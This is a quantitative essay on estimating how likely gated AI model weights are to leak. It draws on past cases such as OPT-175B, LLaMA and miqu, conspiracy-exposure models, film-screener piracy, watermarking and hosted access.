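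None of these authors claims that a leak is certain. That claim is more common in informal discussion, as when a Hacker News commenter called a leak of OPT-175B inevitable. The claim is still worth testing, because a simple calculation seems to support it.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that each recipient has the same probability p of ever leaking the weights, and that no recipient's behaviour affects anyone else's. One recipient keeps the weights private with probability 1 − p. Two recipients both do so with probability (1 − p)², and n recipients with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them leaks is therefore

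P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient's chance of leaking, p, is 0.1%, a group as large as the 668 recipients of OPT-175B would have a 49% chance of at least one leak, and the chance would reach 95% at 2,995 recipients. If p is 1%, it would reach 95% at only 299 recipients. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/p recipients to reach 95%.

| Recipients | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
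| 4 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 668 | 6.5% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

It is hard to know which column applies. With 668 recipients, a leak is unlikely if p is 0.01% but almost certain if p is 1%. OPT-175B is some evidence against the right-hand column, because it probably stayed contained for at least seven months. If each of 668 recipients had had a 1% chance of leaking it in that time, the chance of no leak would have been about 1 in 800.

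### Adding time

The basic formula has no dates in it, but a forecaster usually wants the chance of a leak by a particular day. Suppose instead that each recipient has a constant leak rate r, the expected number of leaks for each day that one recipient holds the weights. Divide t days into many short intervals. In an interval of length d, a recipient leaks with probability of about rd and keeps the weights private with probability 1 − rd. Multiplying that second probability over all t/d intervals gives a number that approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals shrink. For n independent recipients it becomes e^(−rnt), so the chance of a leak within t days is

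P = 1 − exp(−rnt)

The two formulas agree if p stands for each recipient's chance of leaking within those t days, which is 1 − exp(−rt).

The chance of a leak depends here only on the number of recipient-days, which is the number of recipients multiplied by the days they hold the weights. Ten recipients over 30 days make 300 recipient-days. Suppose, for illustration, that leaks occur at a rate of one per 100,000 recipient-days. Doubling the number of recipients would then halve the average wait for the first leak. That wait would average 10,000 days, or about 27 years, with 10 recipients, 150 days with 668, and 33 days with 3,000.

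A claim that a leak is "certain" therefore needs a deadline. If the leak rate never falls, even a single recipient will eventually leak the weights, but at the invented rate the chance of a leak would take about 820 years to reach 95%.

The choice between the formulas also affects whether a developer should expect the risk to continue after it stops approving recipients. If people mostly leak a model when they first receive it, each approval brings a one-off risk, and little risk remains a few weeks after the last approval. But if the risk continues for as long as recipients hold the files, for example because somebody could break into their servers on any day, it keeps accumulating even without new approvals. LLaMA's leak within a week fits a one-off risk better, but one case is too little evidence to choose between the formulas.

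### Large lists and long gates

For any fixed p above zero, the chance of a leak approaches 100% as the number of recipients grows, but this limit doesn't show how quickly the chance rises. If p is one in a billion, it would take about three billion recipients for the chance to reach 95%.

Real recipient lists are finite, and some are very short. OpenAI named four partner institutions for GPT-2. Even if each had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be only 3.9%. By contrast, a model installed on three million phones would have a 95% chance of leaking if one owner in a million were able to extract the weights and willing to post them. MIRI's warning applies much more strongly to consumer devices than to a research programme with 50 members.

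The length of the restriction matters just as much. Suppose that 668 people receive a model on the first day and that the invented leak rate applies. The chance of a leak during the restriction is 18% if the developer plans to publish the weights after 30 days, and over 99.9% if it wants to keep them restricted for five years.

### Recipients who leak for the same reasons

The assumption that recipients act independently is probably the weakest part of the calculation. They all hold the same model, so they face similar temptation to leak it and similar pressure from people who want a copy.

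If half of all gated models were so dull that nobody would ever leak them, and each recipient of the other models had a 0.2% chance of leaking, the average p would still be 0.1%. With 668 recipients, each of the more attractive models would have a 74% chance of leaking. For a developer who could not tell which kind of model it had, the overall chance would be 37%, compared with 49% in the basic calculation. Adding recipients could never raise that chance above 50%, because half of the models would never leak.

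If each recipient of a dull model has a 0.001% chance of leaking it, rather than no chance, the overall chance of a leak does approach 100% as recipients increase. However, it takes about 230,000 recipients to reach 95%, compared with about 3,000 in the basic calculation, even though the average p has hardly changed. This is because the potential leakers are concentrated in the attractive releases, where several people may be willing to leak the same model, but only the first leak ends containment.

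The split into halves is invented, but if p depended heavily on the model, one would expect a large gap like the one between OPT-175B and LLaMA, which Meta offered on similar terms.

Shared causes weaken the general claim that a long enough list of recipients makes a leak nearly certain for any model. They do not make every gate safer. A developer who knows that its model is attractive should use the 74% figure, not the average.

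A developer can also leak its own model, as Meta may have done with Llama 3.1 405B, and then no recipient is involved at all. To allow for such mistakes, one can add the developer's own leak rate per day, m, to the formula:

P = 1 − exp(−(rn + m)t)

If m is much larger than rn, cutting the list from 50 recipients to 10 hardly reduces the risk, and the developer would do better to check its own servers.

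### Recipients who differ from one another

As long as each recipient's chance of leaking is small, the overall chance of a leak depends on the sum of those individual chances. A few careless recipients can therefore add more risk than hundreds of careful ones.

Suppose a developer first approves 600 well-known researchers, each with a 0.02% chance of leaking the weights. The chance that at least one of them does so is 11%. The developer then becomes overwhelmed by applications and approves 68 more people after only a quick look at their forms. If each of these has a 1% chance of leaking, the overall chance rises to 55%, although the list has grown by only 11%. Later approvals may well be riskier if the same few employees have to check a growing pile of applications.

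The official list may also undercount holders, because recipients may share the files informally. If each of 668 recipients gave the files to two colleagues, there would be 2,004 holders. If each holder had a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of a leak would rise from 49% to 87%. The real figure could be higher still, since the colleagues never signed the developer's terms. Even signed terms may not help much. Gipiškis et al. note that user agreements often do little in practice to prevent unauthorised distribution.

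Their point about tracing leaks suggests another way for the risk to grow faster than the number of recipients. People may be more willing to leak when many others could be suspected. If p rose from 0.01% with 100 recipients to 0.1% with 1,000, the chance of a leak would go from 1% to 63%, compared with about 10% if p stayed at 0.01%. A developer can counter this by marking each copy, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. A leaker among 1,000 recipients is then as easy to identify as one among ten, unless they remove the mark.

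### One leak is enough, and the copies remain

People who expect a leak have a good reply to much of this. One person can make the weights public, and the developer can't undo it. Recipients also keep their copies, so recipient-days keep accumulating after the developer stops approving anyone. At the invented leak rate, a closed list of 100 recipients has a 95% chance of a leak within about eight years.

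However, this requires the leak rate to stay constant for all that time. People lose interest in old models and delete large files they no longer use. If the leak rate halves every year and the 100 recipients start with 0.001 expected leaks per day, the expected total over all future time is 0.001 × 365/ln 2, or about 0.53. The chance that the weights ever leak is then 1 − exp(−0.53), or 41%.

The documented cases partly support both views. Miqu leaked when Mistral already had newer models, and a public copy of AlphaFold 3 appeared although free substitutes existed, so age and competition do not reduce the leak rate to zero. But a late leak often matters less. Once outsiders had rebuilt GPT-2, for example, a leak would have added little to what the public could already do. For someone worried about misuse, the important figure is the chance of a leak while nobody can get the same capability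 elsewhere. That period may last only months, in which case the chance of an eventual leak covers too long a time.

### Grimes's model of conspiracies

Other researchers have studied how long groups can keep secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculated how soon a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would come to light through the people involved. If each of N people has a probability p of exposing the secret per year, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

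L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming to light by the time it did. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme involved at most 30,000 people and lasted six years, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, involved 6,700 people over 25 years and gives almost the same figure. A scandal over unreliable FBI forensic tests involved 500 people over six years and gives about 245 in a million. Using the lowest estimate, Grimes found that a group must have no more than about 2,500 members to keep the risk of exposure below 5% over five years. A moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 3.7 years.

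The original paper miscalculated the risk for groups that change in size, because its formula applied the current number of conspirators to the whole period since the conspiracy began. In one example, 5,000 conspirators gradually died off, and the chance of exposure rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. This is impossible, because the chance that a conspiracy has been exposed by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) added up the risk over time instead, so the chance of exposure rose in every example. Grimes's conclusions about groups of constant size did not change.

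The same mistake is easy to make with gated releases. If a developer approves ten people a day for 100 days, it ends up with 1,000 recipients but averages only about 500 over the period, for a total of about 50,000 recipient-days. Counting all 1,000 recipients for the full 100 days would double that total and, at the invented leak rate, raise the estimated chance of a leak from 39% to 63%.

The correction left another problem in place. The expression in square brackets can never exceed 1, which limits the expected number of exposures to one a year. The formula with rnt has no such limit. Even if everyone on Earth knew the secret, the modelled chance of exposure would be only 63% in the first year and would take three years to reach 95%. Grimes kept this expression in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The limit makes little difference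 for small groups with a low p. For gated models it would be badly misleading, because it holds the chance of a leak in the first week to 1.9%, however many recipients there are, and LLaMA leaked within about a week.

Grimes's estimates of p are also a poor guide to leaks of weights. Even at his highest estimate, a group of 668 people would have only about a 14% chance of exposure in a year. OPT-175B, with at least that many approved recipients, probably became public within seven to 14 months. This could be bad luck, but model weights may also leak more easily than conspiracies. A conspirator who talks may go to prison, whereas someone who posts weights anonymously may feel they are doing the public a favour. An approved recipient can also be an entire laboratory, so more people may have access than the number of recipients suggests.

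The estimates are also biased because Grimes could use only conspiracies that had come to light. He accepts that this may make p too high, but argues that his high counts of the people involved more than offset it. For example, he counted the agency's entire staff for PRISM. Estimates of p from famous model leaks have the same bias, usually without an inflated head count to offset it.

### The unilateralist's curse

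Approving only people with good intentions may not keep p close to zero. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, considers a group in which any member can take some action alone, and each member sincerely tries to judge whether the action would do good. Everyone makes errors, and a harmful action happens as soon as one person overestimates its value enough to go ahead. A larger group is more likely to contain such a person.

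A leak of restricted weights fits this description. Suppose that publishing a model has a value of −1 on some scale, and that each recipient's estimate of that value has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each recipient then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be good. If recipients act on their conclusions, the chance that at least one publishes is 58% with five recipients and 97% with 20. If the harm is three times as great, only about one recipient in 740 makes this mistake, but a group of 668 still has a 59% chance of containing at least one who does.

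These figures again assume that recipients' errors are independent. But recipients read the same news and talk to one another, so their errors will partly coincide, and each additional recipient will add less risk. Many people who believe that publication would be good will still keep their promise to the developer. The curse covers only leaks that somebody thinks are justified, not accidents such as forgetting to make a folder private.

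Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should give weight to the judgement of the group instead of acting on their own. For a gated release, the developer could give recipients a way to argue for publication and see what the others think. A recipient who learned that nearly everyone else disagreed might reconsider. The three philosophers acknowledge that this rule would not obviously have been good for the world in the past, since dissidents acting alone were behind much of what people now regard as progress. Some leakers presumably see themselves as such dissidents, and a developer's access terms are unlikely to change their minds.

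### Recipient numbers in the US inquiry of 2024

An executive order of October 2023 called for a report on powerful AI models with "widely available" weights but did not clearly define the term. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In its February 2024 request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA asked whether the level of distribution should define wide availability. It gave 10,000 entities, one million entities and open publication as examples.

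Several organisations avoided giving a number. Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed any definition of "widely available" based on how many people had downloaded a model. He preferred one based on whether anyone can find the weights online and download them for free, and would include gated models if approval is automatic. Hugging Face (2024) wanted NTIA to consider the breadth of access as well as its scale, since a gated model can be open to many kinds of researchers without being open to a large number. Meta referred the agency to guidance that classifies releases by type, published by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Meta had worked with.

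NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) applies the term "widely available" to models whose developers have released the weights openly to the public, and sets no threshold. It treats access for vetted researchers separately. A note in the report quotes GitHub's comment that even publicly posted material is obscure by default, so wide availability depends on whether people discover it. Hardly anyone noticed the public copy of OPT-175B, for example.

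NTIA was defining a category for policy, not predicting leaks, so the lack of a threshold is no evidence against the certainty argument. But a rule that used this definition would treat a model with 10,000 vetted recipients like one with ten, since neither would be widely available in NTIA's sense. In the basic calculation, by contrast, the model with 10,000 recipients would have a 95% chance of leaking if each recipient's chance was just 0.03%. With one million recipients, a chance of three in a million each would give the same result.

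## Estimating how long a new gated release will hold

Suppose a developer plans to give a model's weights to 40 organisations for 90 days and then publish them. If all 40 get the files on the first day, they will hold them for a total of 3,600 recipient-days. A forecaster can use past leaks to estimate the chance that the weights become public early, but the estimate ranges from about 2% to about 95%, depending on which leak it is based on.

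### A leak rate from a single case

A rough leak rate is one leak divided by the number of recipient-days before it. Multiplying that rate by the example's 3,600 recipient-days gives the expected number of leaks, x. If the rate is constant, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−x).

The estimate for OPT-175B assumes that all 668 recipients Meta had approved by day 84 held the weights from the start, and that a public copy appeared after 300 days. That makes 200,400 recipient-days, so x is 3,600/200,400, or 0.018, and the chance of a leak is about 2%. The same steps give 40% for LLaMA, assuming 1,000 recipients, and 95% for miqu, assuming ten customers.

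| Comparison case | Recipients | Days | Recipient-days | Chance of a leak in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-175B | 668 (Meta's count on day 84) | 300 (assumed) | 200,400 | 2% |
| LLaMA, first guess | 1,000 (assumed) | 7 | 7,000 | 40% |
| LLaMA, press figure | 4,000 (reported) | 7 | 28,000 | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion | 1,000 (planned) | 7 | 7,000 | 40% |
| miqu | 10 (assumed) | 123 (upper limit) | 1,230 | 95% |

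The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company. The earlier comparison with OPT-175B lacked this press figure, and including it lowers the estimate from 40% to 12%. It is unclear how many of the 4,000 already had the files when the model leaked. If Meta approved them at a steady pace over the week, they had held the weights for only about 14,000 recipient-days in total, and the estimate rises to 23%.

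Recipient numbers probably explain part of the gap between the two Meta models. LLaMA had about six times as many recipients as OPT-175B and leaked roughly 43 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about seven for other differences to explain.

The uncertainties about OPT-175B matter less. If approvals rose steadily to 668 by day 84 and then stopped, the plausible dates for the public copy give an estimate between 1.4% and 2.1%. If the possible October 2022 copy was real, the estimate is about 5%. Nobody has published a customer count for miqu, so its estimate assumes ten. With three customers, the estimate would be above 99.9%, and with 50 it would be 44%.

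The units also need to match. Meta counted entities for OPT-175B, but the LLaMA figure is for researchers. If five people at each of the 40 organisations can open the files, the example has 18,000 person-days instead of 3,600, and the estimate from the LLaMA rate rises from 12% to 47%.

### Choosing the comparison case

The leak rate for miqu is about 160 times the rate for OPT-175B. More accurate dates or recipient counts for a single case usually change its estimate by a factor of two to four, so the choice of case affects the result far more than the accuracy of its inputs.

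Combining the cases still requires choosing how to weight them. Adding up the recipient-days for OPT-175B, LLaMA (with 4,000 recipients), Stable Diffusion and miqu gives four leaks in 236,630 recipient-days, or a 6% chance of a leak in the example. OPT-175B accounts for 85% of those recipient-days, so it largely determines the result. Pooling makes sense if all four models had the same underlying leak rate, which is hard to believe. A forecaster who thinks the new model is equally likely to resemble any of the four should average their separate estimates, which gives 37%.

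It is better to choose a comparison case by the model's characteristics, before doing the arithmetic. Based on the earlier cases, a model well ahead of anything the public can download should be compared with LLaMA or Stable Diffusion. OPT-175B is a better match for a model that few people can run and that has free alternatives. Miqu is the closest match when the recipients are business customers, but it is the least reliable of the four because its customer count is missing.

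All these estimates assume that the risk continues for as long as recipients hold the files. If people leak a model only when they first receive it, the 90 days are irrelevant and the chance of a leak depends on the number of deliveries. LLaMA had one leak in 4,000 deliveries, which gives about 1% for 40 organisations, and OPT-175B had one in 668, which gives 6%. LLaMA, which leaked in a week, now gives the lower estimate instead of the higher one. A forecaster who doesn't know which assumption is right should calculate the risk under both.

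Rates from leaked cases also run high because the table includes only releases that leaked. Even without that selection, an estimate from one leak is too high 63% of the time if the true rate is constant, because 63% of waits are then shorter than the average wait. Such an estimate is also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the LLaMA estimate of 12% runs from 0.3% to 38%, before allowing for any uncertainty about the figure of 4,000 recipients.

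Including censored cases corrects the first problem, because a release that has not leaked adds recipient-days without adding a leak. If ten releases comparable to LLaMA had each gone to 100 recipients and stayed contained for 200 days, they would add 200,000 recipient-days. The rate would fall to one leak in 228,000 recipient-days, and the chance of a leak in the example would fall from 12% to 1.6%.

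The one documented case of this kind is too small to help with this estimate. OpenAI's four partner institutions held the largest GPT-2 for about 180 days, or 720 recipient-days. Even at miqu's very high leak rate, a release of that size would have had a 56% chance of staying contained. Being 95% confident that releases like the example leak less than 5% of the time would require 59 in a row without a leak.

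### Fewer recipients, shorter gates and batches

A developer can change the number of recipients, how long they hold the weights, or the leak rate. The table shows the effect of each change separately, using the LLaMA rate with 4,000 recipients.

| Change to the example | Term affected | Recipient-days | Chance of a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 3,600 | 12% |
| 20 organisations instead of 40 | Number of recipients | 1,800 | 6% |
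| 30 days instead of 90 | Days | 1,200 | 4% |
| Ten organisations every 15 days | Days per recipient | 2,700 | 9% |
| Marked copies, if they halve the leak rate | Leak rate | 3,600 | 6% |
| Hosted access only | Number of recipients, now zero | 0 | The developer's own risk only |

Halving the list of organisations with access roughly halves the risk of a leak only when that risk is already low. At miqu's rate, going from 40 organisations to 20 reduces the chance of a leak from 95% to 77%. The direct evidence that shorter lists leak less is weak, since miqu leaked from a short list and OPT-175B stayed contained with a long one. The effect also depends on whether the 20 organisations removed are the careless ones.

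The film industry offers a little evidence on whether distributing fewer copies delays leaks. Byers, Cranor and colleagues studied 312 popular films from 2002 and 2003 in *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process*, and recommended sending out fewer copies. They note that Sony cancelled test screenings of *Men in Black 2*, and that the film did not appear on a site that indexes pirated films until 126 days after its cinema release. But only seven films in the study appeared on the site before their cinema release, so *Men in Black 2* probably wouldn't have appeared there before its release even if Sony had held the screenings.

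Shortening the gated period reduces the risk of a leak if the developer publishes the weights when it ends. If the developer instead asks recipients to delete the files after 30 days, it can't check that they did, and anyone who keeps a copy can still leak it. Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 both leaked within about two weeks, so even a short gate can fail. Shortening it makes little difference if the risk comes mostly when the weights are delivered.

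Releasing weights in batches gives later recipients less time with them. In the table, the last ten organisations get 45 days instead of 90, which accounts for much of the gain in safety. Batches also let a developer stop approving people if it learns of a problem, such as a recipient who has shared a password. Meta AI planned to refine its release strategy for OPT-175B in this way as feedback came in. OPT-175B stayed contained much longer than LLaMA, which went to thousands of people within days, but the models differed in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

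### Marked copies and film screeners

Marking each recipient's copy affects the leak rate but not the number of recipient-days. The halved rate in the table is a guess, because no one has compared leaks of marked and unmarked weights. After the LLaMA leak, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, suggested in its newsletter copying the film industry, which marks the "screeners" it sends out before a film's official release.

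Screeners, the copies of new films that studios send to awards voters, provide much more data than AI models do. Nakashima (2011) reported in *In awards season, movie leakers are 'Enemy Within'* that studios sometimes send as many as 20,000 discs per film. For the 2009 Oscars, TorrentFreak (2009), a news site about piracy, found that 20 of the 26 nominated films had gone to voters as DVD screeners. All but a handful of the 20 leaked, on average six days after voters received them. If each film had gone to 20,000 people, that would be one leak per 120,000 recipient-days, or 3% in the 40-organisation example. With 5,000 discs per film, it would be 11%.

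These rates again come only from leaked copies. A year later, studios sent out screeners of 30 of the 34 nominated films, and 14 of those films leaked as screeners, according to /Film's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before*. If the 14 leaked after six days and the other 16 stayed contained for 60, with 20,000 recipients each, the rate would be about 12 times lower, and the chance in the example would be about 0.2%. /Film also gives a median of 21 days to a leak, but it counts from the cinema release rather than from delivery to voters, so this figure is not comparable with the six days.

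Marks help to trace leaks. Nakashima reports that investigators used them to convict two men after screeners of *Slumdog Millionaire* and other films leaked. They also traced a copy of *Red* to a television show that had been responsible for another leak in the previous four months. Disney, which owned the show, then let only a few key employees receive screeners. Tracing leaked AI weights would likewise come too late to contain that model, but it could help the developer exclude a careless recipient from the next release.

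It is much less clear whether marks prevent leaks. In Byers and colleagues' sample, pirated copies with visible marks appeared an average of 52 days after the cinema release, compared with 100 days for the whole sample. But studios tend to mark the early copies, so we can't learn much about whether marks deter leaks or speed them up by comparing marked and unmarked copies. One man blacked out the marks on an early copy of *The Hulk* before posting it, although the studio could still identify the source from what remained.

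He had got the film from a friend, who had got it from an employee of an advertising firm. Studio executives and law enforcement officials told Nakashima that the person who uploads a screener is usually several steps away from the recipient, who often doesn't know about the upload. The founder of TorrentFreak likewise said in the BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy* that copying probably happens somewhere along the delivery chain. A mark identifies the recipient, so it can do little to deter an uploader whom nobody can connect to that recipient, but it may still make the recipient lock the disc away. A developer that marks its weights should therefore tell recipients about the mark and make clear that they are responsible for copies their colleagues make.

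Screener leaks later became rare, but the films were no better contained. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*, screeners of all Oscar contenders commonly leaked in the early 2000s, but fewer than 10% did by 2021. The site attributes most of the decline to shorter release windows and streaming premieres, which gave pirates other ways to get a good copy early. A few weeks before the 2022 ceremony, only three screeners had leaked, but high-quality copies of 88% of the nominated films were already online.

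The analogy with AI weights fails here. Even if awards voters don't leak a film, it can still leak from a cinema, a DVD factory or a streaming service, whereas restricted weights can usually leak only from approved recipients, the developer or its hosting partners. Nearly every Oscar contender also has a large audience, but few people would want or be able to run some gated models. A pirated film has to look like the original, so a watermark is hard to remove without damaging the picture. People routinely compress and retrain model weights, so a watermark in them has to survive much larger changes.

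Marks did not prevent the miqu leak either, or the LLaMA leak if Analytics India Magazine is right about LLaMA's tracing code. Two failures do not show that marks are useless, because the leaks they deter go unreported, but a forecaster has no good reason to assume that marks reduce the leak rate more than modestly.

### Protected weights and hosted access

Some researchers have tried to let people run a model on their own computers without revealing its original weights. One such scheme, TaylorMLP, replaces some of the weights with other numbers that produce nearly the same answers, but the model runs up to eight times slower. The scheme is also meant to make the model hard to retrain.

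Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, found that TaylorMLP is insecure. For each protected weight W, the developer publishes several numbers of the form

Θₙ = W × f⁽ⁿ⁾(x)/n!

Here f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of a publicly known function, and x is hidden. Dividing one of these numbers by another cancels W and leaves x as the only unknown. An attacker can solve for x on an ordinary computer and then calculate W. Yang and colleagues tested six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. The most expensive attack took under ten minutes and would have cost $0.22 on a rented machine.

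Even a secure version of this scheme would not have contained the model in the sense used here, because TaylorMLP needs no secret key and anyone who finds a posted copy can run it. This kind of protection limits what people can do with a leaked copy, which could still be useful if the main worry is that they will train away the model's refusals. Yang and colleagues recommend that future schemes come with an exact statement of what they protect against and a mathematical proof, and that they be tested with deliberate attacks before anyone relies on them. They also point out that a developer may be unable to switch to another scheme once people have the files. A forecast should assume that a protected format adds no protection unless it has passed such tests.

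Hosted access has a much better justification because no recipients get the weights. The only remaining risk is that somebody takes them from the developer or its hosting partners, which could also happen under a gated release. RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights, notes that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the weights. A developer can therefore keep them behind an interface that resists copying, except when researchers need to inspect or alter them.

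Film studios have moved in a similar direction. In 2011, Fox Searchlight offered nearly 100,000 voters in the Screen Actors Guild awards a download that expired 24 hours after viewing. By 2026, the Academy's more than 10,000 members could watch nominated films on its own streaming platform, according to Variety India's *Oscars 2026* (2026). Even so, two screeners appeared online in January 2025, apparently taken from online viewing services, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirates Surprise as Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025).

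Those leaks are poor evidence that hosted AI models will leak. A streaming service has to send viewers the whole film, and they can record it, if necessary by pointing a camera at the screen. A hosted model sends only its answers, not its weights, even to an intruder.

### Checking a forecast

A useful forecast names a deadline and defines a leak, so that it can be checked against what happens. "This model will probably leak" does neither, and could still come true in 2040. A better forecast is "There is a 12% chance that strangers can download the real weights within 90 days of first delivery."

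Readers of a forecast should next check where its leak rate came from. If it comes from one case, somebody should repeat the calculation with another, and the forecaster should be able to explain why the first is a better match. The estimate is probably too high if it is based only on famous leaks, and probably too low if it counts hosted models as successful gates. Readers should also check whether "recipients" means people or organisations, and whether late recipients are counted for the whole period.

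The estimated chance of a leak should fall as time passes without one. Suppose a forecaster starts with the 37% average of the four cases, and the model hasn't leaked after 30 days. Allowing only for the shorter time remaining lowers the estimate to 31%. But the absence of a leak is also evidence that the model is not like miqu, which at its estimated rate would have had a 62% chance of leaking by then. Reweighting the four cases accordingly lowers the estimate to 21%. If leaks happen mostly at delivery, it should fall further.

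The outcome of one release is weak evidence of which forecaster was right. Weights are almost as likely to stay contained for 90 days if the chance of a leak in that period is 12% as if it is 2%. A forecaster's record over dozens of releases would be more informative, but no such record exists for gated models.

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

The chance of a leak can make a gate look worse than it is, because a leak on day 80 counts the same as a leak on day 2. For a temporary gate, the expected number of days before a leak or the planned publication is often more useful. With a constant rate of L leaks per day across all recipients, it is

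E = (1 − exp(−Lt))/L

In the example, the weights stay contained for an average of 89 of the 90 days at OPT-175B's leak rate, 84 at LLaMA's and 29 at miqu's. The estimated chance of a leak varies by a factor of more than 50 across these cases, but the average time contained varies only by a factor of about three.

If the delay has to reach a certain length, readers need the chance that it will, because the average alone isn't enough. For example, if defenders need 60 days to deploy their protection, the chance that the weights stay contained for at least that long is 92% at LLaMA's rate and 14% at miqu's.

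Gating mainly hurts people who are not on the approved list. When Meta published its count, over 3,800 requests for OPT-175B were pending or had been unsuccessful, although some of those applicants may have had no serious project. Even after a leak, researchers who respect the developer's terms must still wait for access because they will not use a leaked copy.

One way to compare the two sides is to assign a benefit B to each day the weights stay out of public reach and a harm C to each day other researchers go without them. The gate is better than immediate publication if B × E is greater than C × 90. At LLaMA's rate, B has to be only 7% greater than C, while at miqu's it has to be about three times as great. Unless B and C are close, the forecast won't change the decision. Whether B is large at all matters more, and it is probably close to zero if the public can already download an equally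 capable model.

With hosted access, the weights would probably stay contained for the full 90 days. Giving them to 40 organisations shortens containment by an average of about six days at LLaMA's leak rate and 61 at miqu's, in return for whatever those organisations can learn only from the weights. The reduction could be much greater with an indefinite gate, because the developer has no plan to publish the weights at all, and 40 recipients would leak them after about 700 days on average at LLaMA's rate. It then makes sense to send the files only to researchers who need to inspect or alter them, and to offer everyone else hosted access.
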